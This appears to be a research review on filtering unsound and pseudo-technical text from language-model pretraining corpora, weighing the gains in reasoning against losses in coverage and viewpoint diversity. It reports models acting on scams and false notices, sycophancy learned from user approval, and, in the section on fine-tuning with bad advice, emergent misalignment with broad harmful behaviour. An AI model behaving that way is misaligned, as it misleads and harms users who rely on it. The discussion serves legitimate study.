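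Post-training alone can greatly change how often a model acts on false claims. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 249 false notices that it should refuse and 249 genuine ones that it should act on. When the model gave a rating first, its rate of harmful action on real scams and false claims fell from 78% to 27%. With the same pretraining and the same amount of fine-tuning, a version trained only on genuine notices rose to 97%, 70 percentage points higher. Training on both kinds of notice gave less protection when nobody asked for a rating. The rate was then 71%, against 98% for the version trained only on genuine notices, and that difference varied a lot between training runs.

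Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Training on that approval could make a model deferential in this way, whatever text it was pretrained on. The software around a model matters too. The six *PseudoBench* agents that ran on GPT-5.4 had resistance scores from 18.6 to 27.4.

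*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tried to trace models' trust in sources to their training data by counting how often documents in public corpora mention a news outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of those outlets. This is weak evidence against an effect of the corpus, because the models' training data is secret and a count of one phrase is a crude measure of reputation.

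*Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on statements of which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% are false. It then measures which of two answers the model prefers, but this tests for false belief rather than credulity.

A direct test would need at least two corpora, one that keeps its pseudo-technical pages and one that replaces them with other pages on the same subjects. The developer would train a model on each and test both models before and after identical post-training. The test claims would concern invented products that appear in neither corpus, so that a false belief learned from the corpus could not be mistaken for credulity. Half of the claims would be sound. Every claim would appear once as the user's own view and once as a stranger's, to separate sycophancy from credulity. The strangers could be fictional people with a known record of being right or wrong. *Whom to Trust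 About the Unseen* (2026) uses this method to keep real reputations from affecting the result.

If the imitation hypothesis is right, the model trained without pseudo-technical text should accept fewer of the unsound claims and about as many of the sound ones. If the exposure hypothesis is right, it should accept more unsound claims. Which model does better could also change between the two rounds of testing, as it did with toxic text, where the 4chan model was worse than the clean one before treatment and better after it. In that case, a developer who tested only the untreated models would choose the wrong corpus.

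## What filtering experiments show about reasoning

Developers usually compare two filters by training a model on each filtered corpus and checking which model scores higher on benchmarks. A higher score doesn't show that the better filter removed more unsound text, because filters also remove spam, navigation menus and gibberish. The gain may also come from recalling more facts rather than reasoning better, and it may disappear with far more training compute.

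### Filtering and benchmark scores

At the scales most researchers can afford, filtering clearly raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares filters using more than 500 models, trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute). Its own filter ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Models trained on the selected pages needed about a fifth of the compute to match models trained without this selection, and about half the compute to match models trained on the DCLM corpus. This implies that DCLM's classifier alone saves a little over half the compute. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight benchmarks than models trained on a random sample.

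These scores are weaker evidence about reasoning. The ten benchmarks in the larger comparison include TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a plausible ending, and none of the ten requires a long derivation. *CuraWeb*'s gains on school maths problems are more relevant to reasoning, but none of these experiments, including Essential-Web's, removed only unsound text.

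The best share of text to keep also grows with compute. In the comparison of 500 models, it was the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and a predicted 30% at 10²³. If the share kept growing tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and selecting pages by score would stop helping. The largest models already use more compute than that. But two points are a poor basis for extrapolation. The pages had already passed simple rules about form, so the trend is no reason to drop those rules.

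### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested whether a developer with enough compute needs any filter. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English stop words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the rules above and similar ones) | 13% |
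| DCLM (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often for many passes, and compared the best results regardless of how much compute they took. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with those trained on the four more loosely filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool outperformed those trained on all five filtered versions after enough training. The largest model trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

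The strict filters may have done worse because they left too little text. DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a billion-parameter model can memorise. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave DCLM 100 million tokens, and the pool still did better. But the comparison assumes that compute is plentiful and text is scarce. A developer with only enough compute to train on a tenth of the crawl still has to select which text to use.

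The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. In a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. In a model with 80 million parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Mohri and colleagues predict from these results that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text on a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at around 10³⁰ FLOPs.

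They reach this figure in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Training takes about 6NM FLOPs, where N is the number of training tokens and M the number of parameters. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the first assumption implies a model with 17 trillion parameters that makes about 42 passes over the pool. The second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, ten times as many. Both estimates extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. The budget is about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast it cites for 2030. For now, these results support filtering for general quality, though they suggest that its benefit is temporary.

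The main measure was prediction loss, averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. A model can even lower its loss by learning false beliefs, because FineWeb-Edu's filter lets some polished nonsense through, and a model that has learned a motor seller's false physics would predict the seller's pages better. The team also ran three benchmarks of easy science questions and everyday common sense, which gave much noisier results but showed roughly the same trends.

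### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues next added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was made-up words of three to eight random letters. The other was extra web pages with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. In larger models, random strings did less harm and shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. The team's explanation is that "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence about the French capital, so the model can learn that the words are related.

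Unlike pseudo-technical text, shuffled text makes no claims, so a model can't learn false ones from it. If the words of the false sentence "heat flows from a cold body to a hot one" were shuffled, a model could learn from them that heat is related to hot and cold bodies, but not that heat flows from cold to hot.

The shuffled pages did cause one kind of damage. The model trained with them lost its advantage when the team measured loss on only the first token of ordinary documents. At that point, there are no earlier words to show whether a document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for both possibilities. After a few words, the model can detect shuffling, and the junk stops interfering. This suggests that large models tolerate junk because they can detect it. They would have much more trouble with a calmly written page about an over-unity motor, which may read like a textbook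 throughout.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The probability of seeing an input x followed by an answer y is p(x) · p(y | x). Random strings change p(x), the mix of inputs the model sees, but they don't change the right answer to any real question. False text changes p(y | x), the answers that follow a given input. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to be highly resistant to changes in the inputs but not to wrong answers. They therefore make an exception for convincing false text in their case against filtering, though they think such text is rare.

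A simple model in the paper shows why size helps with unfamiliar inputs. A linear predictor has to learn several tasks, and the inputs for different tasks never overlap. Its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. If the tasks together contain patterns of strength σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the best predictor's error is

Σ σⱼ² (over all j > r) + unavoidable noise.

With three patterns of strength 3, 2 and 1, a predictor of rank 1 has an excess error of 4 + 1 = 5, one of rank 2 has an excess error of 1, and one of rank 3 has none. A large enough predictor stores the junk tasks separately and has no excess error on the useful ones.

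Extra rank doesn't help when the same input has two conflicting answers. If a fraction p of the examples give the true answer a and the rest give the false answer b, the prediction with the lowest squared error is pa + (1 − p)b. On the supplement topic, where 20% of pages were sound, the prediction would be four fifths of the way from the truth to the seller's claim. A reliable source tag could help by making the inputs different.

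Mohri and colleagues also point out that, in their voting model, a very strict filter can fail by removing nearly all the true pages on a subject. Suppose a filter keeps 2.1% of pages, roughly the share DCLM's filter keeps, and is equally likely to keep true and false ones. If a topic has 20 true pages and 80 false ones, the chance that the filter removes every true page is 0.979²⁰, or about 65%. The chance that it removes every true page and keeps at least one false page is about 53%. Strict filtering could therefore leave a niche topic with only false pages, even if it keeps true and false pages at the same rate on average.

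### Junk tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found much more damage from junk. They continued pretraining four instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1.22 million tokens of posts from Twitter (now X), then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning.

They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement. A junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while a control tweet had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content, and GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk and high quality. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models.

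| Training tweets | Science reasoning | Long documents | Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control, by engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Junk, by engagement | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| High quality, by content | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Junk, by content | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

When junk was defined by engagement, the Llama model scored 14.9 points lower on reasoning after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets. The gap was only about four points for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In 84% of its wrong answers, the Llama model gave no reasoning before the answer. It may simply have learned to write short replies from the thousands of very short posts it was trained on.

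Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage with further instruction tuning, using 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, and with further pretraining on ordinary web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning and 9 points below it on long documents. However, a learning rate ten times lower largely prevented the decline in the first place.

This junk was popular or shallow, but not pseudo-technical. Tweets with fewer than 30 tokens are too short to contain a derivation, and selecting for popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, more than selecting for short length alone (10.0). The content definition is closer to unsound text because it includes conspiracy theories and unsupported claims, though it also includes clickbait and boasts about holidays. Junk selected by content did less harm, and the harm to reasoning disappeared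 when a fifth of the tweets were high quality. Xing and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of misinformation and leave it for future work.

The timing of the junk probably matters too. Mohri and colleagues mixed theirs into ordinary text from the start of training, whereas the tweets came last and, at the highest dose, weren't mixed with other text. A later version of the brain-rot paper, subtitled "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X", limits its findings to that data and those models. Independent groups don't seem to have replicated the findings yet.

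### Worked solutions with errors in them

Other experiments corrupt the reasoning itself, which makes the training text closer to a crank derivation. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long worked maths solutions written by a reasoning model. They then repeated the training with flawed versions of the solutions and averaged the accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

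| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All intermediate steps deleted | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Breaking the order of the steps removed the whole benefit of training, while wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Even that loss may be partly chance, because about 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from a difference of three problems out of 30 on one competition, AIME 2024.

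In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), fine-tuning on just 50 solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as fine-tuning on 50 correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests this is because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps. The large model had also learned its mathematics in pretraining, so the solutions mainly had to teach it to work at length and check itself. A perpetual-motion argument with correct algebra and one false premise could teach these habits too, but maths benchmarks wouldn't reveal whether the model had also learned the false premise.

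Errors did far more damage to a small model when they ran consistently through each solution. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on school maths problems. They changed one step of a solution, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, then recalculated the later steps so that they followed correctly from the mistake. The share of problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt.

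The damage depended on the kind and position of the error:

- Changing the first equation hurt more than changing the last one.
- Inserting a random number hurt less than the other five kinds of error, which included missing steps, extra steps and wrong operations.
- Correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer hurt most, and wrong reasoning followed by the right answer hurt least.

The result for random numbers fits the finding that models learn coherent false rules more easily than scattered errors, since swapping multiplication and division is a rule. The fit is imperfect because the arithmetic mistakes also varied at random but did more harm. Pseudo-technical text often resembles these corrupted solutions more than the shuffled ones, because a typical crank argument keeps its steps in order and carries an early mistake through to the end.

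Reinforcement learning then repaired nearly all of the damage. When Misra and colleagues rewarded the models for correct final answers, accuracy rose to about 60% whatever the starting solutions had been like. Starting from eight wrong three-line sums gave 69.3%, while reinforcement learning with no examples reached only 35%. The model learned how to lay out an answer from the wrong sums and learned the arithmetic from the rewards. This is encouraging for mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, but much less so for made-up biochemistry, where a developer has no answer key to base rewards on.

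Small models trained from scratch give a better idea of what pretraining on bad reasoning might do. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained the models on problems that took up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones, where always guessing zero would score about 15%.

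| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No solution, only the answer | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on solutions from other problems gave worse results than training without solutions on problems of familiar length, and neither kind of training carried over to longer problems. Lightly scrambling the solutions did not reduce answer accuracy, even though the models copied the scrambling and never wrote a fully valid solution. A benchmark that checks only answers could therefore miss a filter's effect on sound reasoning. Even for the model trained on correct solutions, 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6%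 at 23 came from invalid solutions. More than half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had no syntax or arithmetic errors, and the program found the fault only by comparing them with the problem.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Errors can improve reasoning if the text corrects them. In another *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li, with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu, pretrained models on the same kind of word problem. Before a step in a solution, they sometimes inserted the start of a wrong step, a calculation whose inputs were not yet known. They then added a marker that meant "go back", followed by the correct step.

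Training with a 50% chance of such a mistake before each step raised accuracy on one set of the hardest problems from 78% to 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one whose data included mistakes trained on fewer problems. The mistakes didn't have to be masked from the training loss, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. Models trained with lower error rates rarely made mistakes they had to retract.

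Timing mattered here as well. When the team pretrained a model on correct solutions and then taught it corrections with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of weights, accuracy did not improve significantly. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as much training as pretraining on the corrections would have.

The experiment also suggests that a model can learn a good deal about detecting errors without reading bad arguments. After training only on correct solutions and a slight adjustment, a model could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, though it caught only around 60% of its own mistakes. Letting it try again whenever it noticed a mistake raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. It needed examples of corrections to learn to fix its mistakes.

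The closest web equivalent to the synthetic data is a page that quotes a crank's argument and explains the mistake. The result is a reason for filters to keep such pages, but not crank arguments that appear without a correction. The analogy is loose, because every error in the synthetic data was immediately followed by an explicit correction, while a physicist's refutation may come several paragraphs later or on another site.

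### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Training on wrong answers in one subject can also change how a model behaves in others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they usually measure it by asking open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains models on subtly risky financial advice, such as putting emergency savings into volatile investments, and tests them with 56 of these questions.

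The training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is closer to pseudo-technical text, because it includes health, maths and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused significant misalignment. Subtle errors, which are harder for a filter to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

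Pretraining differs from this kind of fine-tuning in several ways. Every fine-tuning example is a reply the model learns to give as its own, whereas a web page is one of billions written by other people. Bad advice also makes up all or much of the fine-tuning data, and diluting it can make a large difference. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. Unsound pages probably make up far less than half of most pretraining corpora. The fine-tuning tests also measured harmful behaviour, not reasoning ability.

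The final stages of pretraining come closest to these conditions, because the set of texts is much smaller and relatively little text follows to counteract a false derivation. A developer who can afford to check only part of a corpus for soundness should probably start with the text used in those stages.

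## What filtering costs in coverage and viewpoint diversity

Filtering text for soundness also removes some good pages, which can reduce a corpus's coverage, its viewpoint diversity or both. Coverage is the range of topics, genres and facts that a corpus contains in usable amounts. A developer can measure it by counting the pages left on each subject or by testing what a trained model knows. Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions and communities whose writing remains in the corpus. A developer can measure it by comparing how often a filter removes different groups' pages. If four of 100 pages on a subject take a minority position and a filter deletes only those four, the corpus keeps 96% of its pages on the subject but no longer includes that position.

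### Technical text lost to general rules

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much technical text a standard filtering pipeline would remove. The company trained Beam, an open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. It used small classifiers to sort web pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology, and everything else, then filtered each group with its own rules. When it ran the usual Gopher-style rules over the technical web text in its final mixture, it found that they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three technical groups. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, or 13% of the unique text in the mixture.

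The rules probably reject so much because equations, code and tables are full of symbols, short lines and repetition. The comparison only counts tokens, so it doesn't measure how much worse a model would be without the rejected text, or whether that text is sound. A crank's derivation can also contain equations and tables.

Reflection AI chose its own rules by how much each one improved quality for the amount of text it removed. With q̄ as the average score that a model judge gives a set of pages, weighted by length, the efficiency of a filter is

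(q̄ of the pages kept − q̄ of all the pages) / share of tokens removed.

Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. A developer could use the same efficiency formula with a soundness score, but the formula ignores how rare a page is. Wrongly deleting the only correct page about an obscure enzyme counts the same as wrongly deleting one of a million pages about photosynthesis, if the two pages have the same score and length.

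Strict filtering also does more harm as training runs grow. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest. The final run was much longer than any of these tests, so the company kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, keeping 56% of the text beat keeping 10% or 20%, whichever classifier scored it.

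### Useful pages with low scores

In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon looked for good training text among pages that developers usually leave out. They split a web corpus into 200 buckets by quality score. Production runs mainly use the top bucket. They then labelled pages with Essential-Web's categories and two new ones for how quickly a page goes out of date and how closely it is tied to one culture.

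The team's best filter kept pages that were written above a general audience's level, contained at least intermediate reasoning and would not go out of date. Only 10.3% of the text in buckets 191 to 199 passed. The team trained models on the text that passed and measured answer loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. The table, partly calculated from the team's figures, shows the change in loss compared with training on the unfiltered top bucket.

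| Benchmark | Filtered text from buckets 191–199 | Filtered text from buckets 150–190 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva-Math | −10.9% | +14% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −2.5% | +18% |
| HumanEval (code) | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| MBPP (code) | −13.7% | −11.1% |

For code, even the lower buckets, once filtered, contained better training text than the top one. For mathematics, the filter reduced the lower buckets' loss by 18% on GSM8K and 26.5% on Minerva-Math, but they still did worse than the top bucket. These are differences in loss, so they don't measure how many more problems a model would solve.

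The gains came with somewhat narrower coverage. On MMLU, which covers subjects from law to medicine, training on the filtered text from buckets 191 to 199 gave a loss about 4% higher than training on the top bucket. Two of the other strict filters raised MMLU loss by more than 5% compared with the unfiltered text they started from. Keeping only "completely universal" pages, such as mathematics and general science, helped with reasoning and code but slightly hurt MMLU. Varshney and colleagues attribute the MMLU decline to the removal of pages on law, social science and regional history.

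They also tested each label separately, including technical correctness, which comes close to the ablation that Essential-Web lacks. Pages labelled "highly correct" generally gave lower losses than the unfiltered text, most clearly on code. This is mildly encouraging for soundness filters, but selecting for the label also excludes every page without technical content, so the gain may come from subject matter rather than correctness.

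### Whose writing the filters remove

Studies of older filters offer some evidence on viewpoint diversity. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's classifier, which had scored reliable and unreliable news alike, on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With other factors held equal, the average score was about seven percentage points lower in an entirely rural county than in an entirely urban one, and one point higher where local home values were double. These effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

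*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page where the owners describe themselves, and tested ten filters on other pages from those sites. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. All five model-based quality filters generally gave lower scores to pages associated with less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages mixed English with other languages, and others were in English but contained names that the software misread.

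These filters may not remove pseudoscience as a side effect. Gopher's rules removed 16% of hypnotherapists' pages, among the lowest rates for any occupation, and 42% of jewellery designers'. Hypnotherapists probably write more paragraphs and fewer product lists. Some of what they write is sound, but the rules don't separate it from the rest.

Newer filters also treat dialects differently. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English, than mainstream English. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The exact shares are unreliable because native speakers who checked samples of the texts that software had identified as African American Language found its features in fewer than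 half.

Across whole corpora, filtering seems to change political balance much less. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.6 to 6.2 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in every corpus it examined. But the corpora's political content was very similar (an average correlation of 0.96), which suggests that the different filters had little effect on it. The left-right balance is a coarse measure, and a filter could preserve it while removing one side of a dispute about diet or vaccines.

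Testing only small models can miss a drop in cultural knowledge that appears in larger ones. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, a filter trained only on English data did as well as the others on tests of cultural knowledge when the models trained on the filtered data had 1 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, it fell behind on one of the tests, but a version trained on many languages did not.

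### Filters meant to reduce harm

Developers also filter out offensive or dangerous text, which, like filtering for soundness, requires judging content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed more of the men's mentions (44.6%) than the women's (33.1%). That classifier discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so a general quality score was also a poor substitute for a harm filter.

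In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences that four pretraining filters and three safety classifiers had judged. For each sentence, the students considered what harm could come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the pretraining filters flagged. One filter flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and a student objected that people with the condition would lose health information. The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political viewpoint, including one accusing Democrats of using asylum rules to bring in voters.

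The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. In the audit, several systems also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of other people. But that comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so it doesn't show how often the filters remove such mentions from ordinary text.

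### Good pages that a soundness filter might remove

None of these studies tested a filter for soundness, which would put different pages at risk of removal. These include pages by scientists with minority positions, because a judge model trained on thousands of statements of the majority view may classify disagreement as error.

Traditional knowledge is harder to grade. In the fourth century, the Chinese physician Ge Hong recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water and drinking the juice to treat intermittent fevers. The chemist Tu Youyou read this around 1971 and realised that heat might be destroying the active ingredient. She switched to low-temperature extraction, which led to the malaria drug artemisinin. Ge Hong's handbook also contains many claims that are false by the standards of modern medicine, so a judge that scored it as a whole might delete the recipe too. But healers also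 used *Aristolochia* plants for centuries, and these cause kidney failure and cancer. A filter should therefore separate reports of what people do from claims that it works. A page can accurately report that villagers use a plant for fever even if the plant has no effect.

Filtering could discard sound work by scientists writing in a second language because of its style. In *CuraWeb*'s labels, scores for logic followed writing quality more closely than reasoning, so a judge might mark down a correct derivation for its grammar. Gururangan and colleagues used a filter to score exam essays by English learners. Essays with a middling exam mark on the baseline question scored 0.06 on average, and GPT-3's random cut-off would keep a page with that score about 0.3% of the time. They had no native speakers' essays for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the filter penalises second-language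 writing as such.

A filter that removes refutations because they quote unsound claims could also remove histories of science. A history of the ether repeats the arguments for it, often at length and in the confident style of the time. Word lists can cause a similar problem because they can't distinguish using a term from discussing it. The word list used to filter C4 removed sex education along with pornography.

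### Stomach ulcers in 1984

In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers, that stress made them worse, and that bacteria could not live in the stomach for long. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren examined 100 consecutive endoscopy patients. In a 1984 paper in *The Lancet*, they reported curved bacteria in 58 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers, and suggested that the bacteria might be an important cause. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize.

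A developer filtering a corpus in 1985 might have 100 pages on the cause of ulcers, 95 attributing them to acid and five to bacteria. Suppose a filter that scores pages by agreement with the consensus would remove 90% of the bacteria pages and 5% of the acid pages, while one that scores evidence and reasoning would remove 20% of each.

| Filter | Acid pages | Bacteria pages | Bacteria share |
|---|---|---|---|
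| None | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Agreement with the consensus | 90.25 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Evidence and reasoning | 76 | 4 | 5% |

These are averages, and if the consensus filter judges each page independently, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of removing all five bacteria pages. In Mohri and colleagues' voting model, with bacteria as the right answer, this filter raises the language model's error by 2.2. The careful filter in the supplement example lowered it by only 1.26.

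A model trained on the unfiltered pages would still give acid as the cause, since 95% of them do. But its training data would also include the bacterial explanation, so it could mention bacteria to a user who asked about other explanations. After consensus filtering, the training data might not include that explanation at all.

Marshall and Warren's paper reported measurements and stated its conclusion with reservations, so it isn't pseudo-technical text, and a filter that judged soundness should keep it. But a filter might instead reject it for disagreeing with the majority view. Alfred Wegener's case for continental drift is harder to judge, because the forces he proposed were too weak to move continents. Most minority claims are also never vindicated, and a developer who kept all of them to avoid losing the few that are right would also keep text promoting free-energy motors.

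Testing a judge on historical cases is difficult because current models are trained on text that reveals how the disputes ended. A judge might pass the 1984 paper only because its training data mentions the Nobel Prize. A fair test would need either a judge trained only on text from before the disputes were resolved, or a set of open disputes and enough time for them to be resolved.

Filtering by today's consensus would remove textbooks from 1980 that attribute ulcers to acid and stress, and perhaps histories that quote them. A model could then learn the right cause of ulcers without learning why competent doctors once believed something else.

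### The objection that filtering hides a judgement

When a developer trains a finished model to reject homeopathy, users can at least see the rejection and argue with it. If the developer instead deletes pages promoting homeopathy before pretraining, users have no sign that anything is missing. The deletion is also hard to reverse, because restoring the pages means training again. It could also affect later models, because a judge model trained on the filtered corpus would have seen less of the missing position than its predecessor did, and would be more likely to remove it from the next corpus.

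Developers' reporting habits support this objection. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention filtering for harm, and they found that recent reports tend to be vaguer than earlier ones. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, says little more than that rules and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality text. If a developer described a soundness filter that briefly, outsiders couldn't tell which scientific claims it had rejected.

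Filtering a page out of one corpus doesn't make it permanently unavailable. Common Crawl keeps the original pages, developers build new corpora for new models, and a search tool can supply a missing page, although a filtered model may trust it too readily. An unfiltered corpus favors whoever publishes most, and sellers write most of the pages about their own motors and supplements. That is a good reason to reject calls for no filtering, but people who want to know what the filter removed still don't have an answer.

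### What each remedy leaves open

A developer could grade arguments and ignore conclusions, as the second filter in the ulcer example does. This protects a careful dissenter, but judging an argument still takes background facts. A judge in 1984 would have wrongly believed that bacteria can't live in stomach acid and might have failed the paper for that reason. Many pages also state facts without arguing for them. A table of melting points, for example, contains no reasoning to grade, so the judge can only check whether the numbers look right.

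Setting thresholds by topic would let a developer be strict about energy machines and lenient about the causes of poorly understood diseases. Separate treatment already works for general quality. Reflection AI's own rules about form removed 68% of the general English text they were applied to but only 15% of the science and technology text. Idahl and colleagues found that the quality of pages from the same pipeline varies so much between languages that a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. But filtering for soundness by topic requires somebody to decide which topics are settled, and in 1984 they would probably have wrongly included the cause of ulcers. A strict threshold might also reject sound pages that look wrong. For example, a heat pump can deliver three times as much energy in heat as it uses in electricity, because it moves heat from outside, and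 a judge looking for over-unity machines might reject a correct page about it.

Keeping disputed text and labelling it preserves coverage. A "disputed" label also does less damage than "unsound" when the minority view turns out to be right. But the label still reflects the developer's judgement, and it can make weak claims look too credible. Calling homeopathy "disputed", for example, suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced. Developers also still have to decide how the model should answer when a prompt contains no label.

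Publishing what was removed deals most directly with the complaint about secrecy. Because C4 was released both with and without its word-list filter, Deas and colleagues could show that the filter made every feature of African American Language they tracked less common. Idahl and colleagues have released more than three billion sets of labels for documents in public corpora, so anyone with access to those corpora can apply a different filter without relabeling the pages. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric reflects one team's choices and that people could misuse the safety labels to find harmful pages. A supplement seller could also use published soundness scores to learn which wording passes. Publication doesn't put anything back into a model that has already been trained, and a company that keeps its training data secret is unlikely to publish a list of what it deleted.

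Few people would read such a list anyway, since a filter that removed 5% of Essential-Web would delete more than a billion pages. A developer could instead give specialists a random sample of the deletions in each subject and ask them the students' two questions, about the harm of keeping each page and the harm of removing it. Choosing specialists who disagree would make the check much more useful, though the developer would still have to decide which disputes deserve a specialist on each side.
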